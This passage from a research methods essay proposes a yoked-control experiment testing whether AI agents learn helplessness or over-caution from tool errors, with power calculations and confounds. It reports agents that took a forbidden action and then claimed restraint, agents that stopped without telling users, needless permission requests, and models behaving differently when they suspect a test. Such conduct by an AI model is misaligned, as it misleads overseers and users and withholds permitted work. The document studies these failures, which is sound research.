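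Liu and colleagues scored these tasks by checking the record of tool calls as well as the agent's final message, because the message alone wasn't enough. In 2.6% of the runs where the agent should have declined, it took the critical action and then claimed to have held back. In another 17.8%, it didn't take the action but never told the user that it had stopped or why.

Each task in AgentAbstain also starts afresh, so an agent that declines one can't be acting on a failure in an earlier task. A test for false lessons needs paired scoring, control over the faults, and a later task on which everything works.

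### A proposed test with three groups

The following proposed test adapts the yoked control from the original experiment on dogs. Each agent begins with six short search jobs, and the errors it encounters depend on its group.

| Group | What happens in the six early jobs |
|---|---|
| Fixable errors | The search tool rejects every query until the agent discovers a requirement, such as a particular date format. The requirement changes with each job. |
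| Yoked errors | The agent gets the errors that a partner in the fixable group got, on the same numbered calls, whatever it writes. |
| No errors | The tool works, and neutral text brings the record up to the same length. |

All errors have the same wording, perhaps "400 Bad Request: invalid query". A more specific message would be true for the fixable group but false for the yoked group, and a yoked agent that followed it and still failed would have good evidence that the tool was broken.

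Six jobs give a yoked agent more chances to notice that its changes make no difference, for example when an unchanged query suddenly succeeds. With only one job, the errors might happen to stop just after the agent reworded its query, and it would reasonably conclude that the new wording had worked.

Some agents in the fixable group won't find every requirement, so researchers should choose requirements that the model nearly always finds in trial runs. They should still keep every agent in the analysis, because dropping those that fail would leave an unusually capable group. This includes yoked agents that quit a job early, even though they see fewer errors than their partners.

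The researchers then restore the search tool and give every agent the same solvable task. The task should take several searches and include at least one ordinary dead end, since a task that one query can solve wouldn't reveal a loss of persistence. A backup tool with less complete results should stay available throughout. The set-shifting test didn't include a case where a tool recovers while its replacement still works.

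Researchers can copy an agent, which they couldn't do with a dog. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sentry*, saved 200 runs at points where their software had detected a failure and continued each one twice from the same state. With advice from the software, agents got past the failure in 60.5% of cases, compared with 33.5% without it. In the proposed test, researchers could save each agent after the early jobs and start separate copies on:

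- the same kind of task with the same tool
- the same kind of task with a different tool
- a different kind of task
- a new session with the agent's persistent memory kept
- a new session with the memory wiped.

If the agent avoids only the original tool, it has probably learned something about that tool. If it also tries less with a different tool on a different task, it has applied the lesson more broadly. If the effect continues in a new session only when the agent keeps its memory, it must depend on what the agent wrote in that memory.

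### What to measure

Few tool calls can mean that an agent has given up or that it is efficient, so researchers should record how often agents quit before finishing and how many different approaches they tried first.

Testers should record when the agent first uses the recovered tool and whether it keeps using it after a success. The most direct measure of over-caution is how often the agent asks permission for something its instructions already allow.

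If the agent can write notes, researchers should check whether a note calls the tool broken, gives a time, and suggests trying again.

The agent's two estimates need separate questions, because a single success rate can't separate its competence from the tool's reliability:

- "If all your tools work, what is the chance that you will complete this task?"
- "If you send a correct query now, what is the chance that the search tool will return results?"

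It would be better to ask a copy of the agent these questions, so that answering them doesn't change the main run. The answers can't replace the behavioural measures, because in the contract experiment some models became much more selective while their stated confidence hardly changed.

### What each explanation predicts

The table shows how an agent with a history of errors should differ from one without, under five explanations.

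| Explanation | Same tool, now working | Another tool or task | "I can do this" | "The tool works" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helplessness | Quits sooner, sometimes even after a success | Quits sooner if the lesson has spread | Lower, unless the agent thinks nobody could succeed | Lower or unchanged |
| Over-caution | Avoids the tool or asks permission | Normal, unless the action seems similar | Unchanged | Unchanged |
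| Correct updating about the tool | Checks it early, then uses it normally | Normal | Unchanged | Lower until a call succeeds |
| Imitation of the transcript | Continues the pattern of errors or quitting | The same, while the old record remains in context | No consistent change | No consistent change |
| Blame of the world | Attributes its own errors to the tool | May blame other tools too | Unchanged or too high | Low, even after successes |

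For helplessness, the important comparison is between the yoked and fixable groups. If the yoked agents quit sooner than agents in both other groups, their lack of control probably contributed to their quitting.

Over-caution could appear in either group with errors, but failed searches may not produce much of it, because they do no harm. A version with a messaging tool would be a better test. The tool would sometimes report an error after sending a message, so an agent that retried would send it twice. Researchers could then repair the tool and see whether the agent still asked before sending anything.

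An agent that does worse after failures may be imitating its earlier mistakes rather than showing learned helplessness. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models do the simple task of keeping a running total, and replaced their earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of mistakes. The more mistakes a history contained, the less accurate the model was on the 100th turn. Accuracy was higher after an error-free history of the same length, so the drop was not due to length alone. Larger models still showed this effect, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not.

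Those histories contained the model's own wrong answers instead of tool errors, so a reasoning agent may still react to a record of failed calls. To find out whether the agent is imitating the record or acting on a belief about the tool, a tester can leave the record in place and tell the agent that the tool was faulty and has been repaired. This should correct a belief about the tool without removing the text. Wiping the record can't distinguish the two explanations, because it would remove both the text to imitate and any belief that depended on it.

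If an agent performs better after its persistent memory is wiped, that does not necessarily mean it held a false belief about its ability, because notes about failure can lower performance in other ways. When Ji and colleagues removed lessons about failures from an agent's notes, its average score on a shopping benchmark rose from 0.335 to 0.391. In one run with such lessons, the agent found a matching product but kept comparing alternatives and never bought it. The proposed test should therefore include copies of the agent whose memory contains accurate general advice about failures but no claim about the search tool or the agent.

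### When the agent really is at fault

An agent that blames its tools for every failure would do well on much of this test, because it would stay confident through the early errors, then try the repaired tool and succeed. The test therefore needs a condition in which the agent itself has made a mistake.

In trial runs, researchers can save the agent's state whenever it sends a query that breaks a documented rule, just before the tool replies. One copy of the agent continues from there with a working tool, which rejects the bad query. For the other copy, the researchers correct the query in the record and disable the tool. Both copies see the same error message, and both can read the documentation and send the example query it contains.

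The copy that made the mistake should correct its query, and the copy facing a real outage should use the backup, wait or report the problem. As in AgentAbstain, the agent gets credit only if both copies respond correctly. An agent that always blames the tool or always blames itself scores zero.

This condition also shows whether uncontrollable errors teach agents to make excuses. If they do, agents from the yoked group should correct their own mistakes less often than agents from the fixable group, even though they saw no more errors than their partners.

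### How many runs it would take

Suppose 80% of agents in the fixable group finish the later task and 70% of yoked agents do. To have an 80% chance of detecting this fall, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no difference, researchers need about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,0.8\times0.2+0.7\times0.3\,]}{(0.8-0.7)^2}\approx 290$$

runs in each group. The 1.96 comes from the risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 from the chance of detecting a real fall. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, provides free software that uses this kind of approximation. *Identical Runs, Different Results* gives a simpler rule for coding agents: 16 times the squared standard deviation, divided by the squared gap. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) would put the requirement here at 296.

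| Fall to detect | Runs per group |
|---|---|
| 80% to 75% | 1,090 |
| 80% to 70% | 290 |
| 80% to 65% | 135 |
| 80% to 60% | 78 |

Three groups of 290 come to 870 runs for one model, not counting the extra copies. If 80% of agents finished in both groups, the researchers could still rule out, with reasonable confidence, a fall of more than about 7 percentage points in the completion rate.

The calculation assumes independent runs, but repeated runs of the same task are not independent. If researchers run each task $m$ times and the results for a task have a correlation of $\rho$, they need $1+(m-1)\rho$ times as many runs. Suppose they reach 290 by running 29 tasks ten times each. If the difference between groups has a correlation of 0.3 within a task, the factor is 3.7, and the 290 runs are equivalent to only about 78 independent ones. The researchers could then detect a fall of 20 points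 but would probably miss one of 10.

*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) reports an experiment with this problem. The researchers calculated how many pairs of runs they needed, then reached that number by running 36 tasks 13 times each. The design effect, which is the factor by which repeating the same tasks inflates the variance, was between 2.4 and 12.4 depending on the model and measure, so the planned power no longer applied. It would have helped to add more tasks rather than more repeats.

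*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that ignoring such groupings can make a result look three times as precise as it is. It also recommends comparing two models on the same questions, which removes some of the noise caused by differences in question difficulty. The same reasoning favours giving all three groups the same tasks.

Miller advises against making the model always write its most likely text so that repeated runs agree, because this changes the behaviour under study and may not reduce the overall noise. Woo and colleagues used exactly repeatable output, which let them attribute any difference between paired runs to the change they had made in the record. But their results don't cover the random sampling that many agents use.

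With five kinds of measure and several versions of the later task, some differences will look significant by chance. When Chandrahas reanalysed a published ranking of nine models and corrected for all 36 possible comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were no longer significant. The simplest protection is to choose one main comparison in advance, such as the difference between yoked and fixable agents in how often they finish the task. A strict correction for ten equally important comparisons would raise the number of runs needed per group from 290 to about 490.

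### What could mislead the test

An agent may suspect the errors are part of a test. It might then persist because it expects a hidden solution, or stop because it thinks stopping is the right answer. Yoked agents might become more suspicious than the others because their errors follow no rule they can find. A difference between the groups could then come from suspicion instead of helplessness.

It is hard to predict how an agent's behaviour will change if it suspects a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites earlier work in which researchers changed models' internal sense of being tested, and the effect on behaviour varied in size and direction between models. *SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which its reasoning suggested that it suspected a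 test, and in 39% of the others. But suspicion doesn't always make a model more careful. In one episode, a model considered that refusing a pouring task might be correct, but it decided that the test probably required pouring, and poured.

Searching the agent's text for suspicion that it is being tested would miss much of that suspicion. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six models and found that each one's internal activity could be used to tell test questions from ordinary conversations. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to test questions showed no sign of suspicion. The internal signal also correlated only weakly, below 0.19, with whether a response mentioned a test. Researchers could ask copies of the agent from each group whether the errors seemed natural. Similar answers across groups would be mildly reassuring, although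 an agent might not report its suspicion even when asked.

Filler text controls for the length of the record, but unrelated documents may distract the agent, and a series of successful searches would give it a better track record than the other groups have. Giving each kind of filler to half of the group without errors would show whether the choice affects the result. Sinha and colleagues found that models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed almost perfectly accurate for 100 turns when their history contained no mistakes, so length alone is probably a bigger problem for small models.

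Model judges can disagree about why an agent stopped. Kaynar and colleagues had two models sort 216 runs into categories such as retry loops, drift from the goal and fabrication, and the two chose the same category in only 67% of cases. They agreed in 94% of cases when they compared the final answers with known correct ones. Judges would probably be even less consistent if asked whether an agent "seems helpless".

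Such errors would also make a real effect harder to detect. If a judge mislabels 15% of runs in each direction, a true fall from 80% to 70% looks like a fall from 71% to 64%, and detecting it takes about 700 runs per group. Software can count calls, completed tasks and uses of the recovered tool without this problem. Researchers would need judges only for notes and requests for permission, and could have people check a sample of the judges' labels.

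Simulated faults may not look or behave like real ones. In Bench2Robust, a call that returns a visible error never takes effect, so retrying is always safe. An agent trained there might learn to retry after any error, even when a payment has already gone through. In more realistic tests by Kaynar and colleagues, the operating system itself refused access to locked files, and a local web server sent real error codes.

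The proposed test could use a local server in the same way, with a schedule of which numbered calls to reject. The harness should put each error in the same place in the record for every group, because Woo and colleagues found that moving an error could change what the agent did next. The researchers should also check how many errors each agent received. In 118 of the 2,100 runs for which Kaynar and colleagues had planned a fault, the agent never made the call that would have triggered it.
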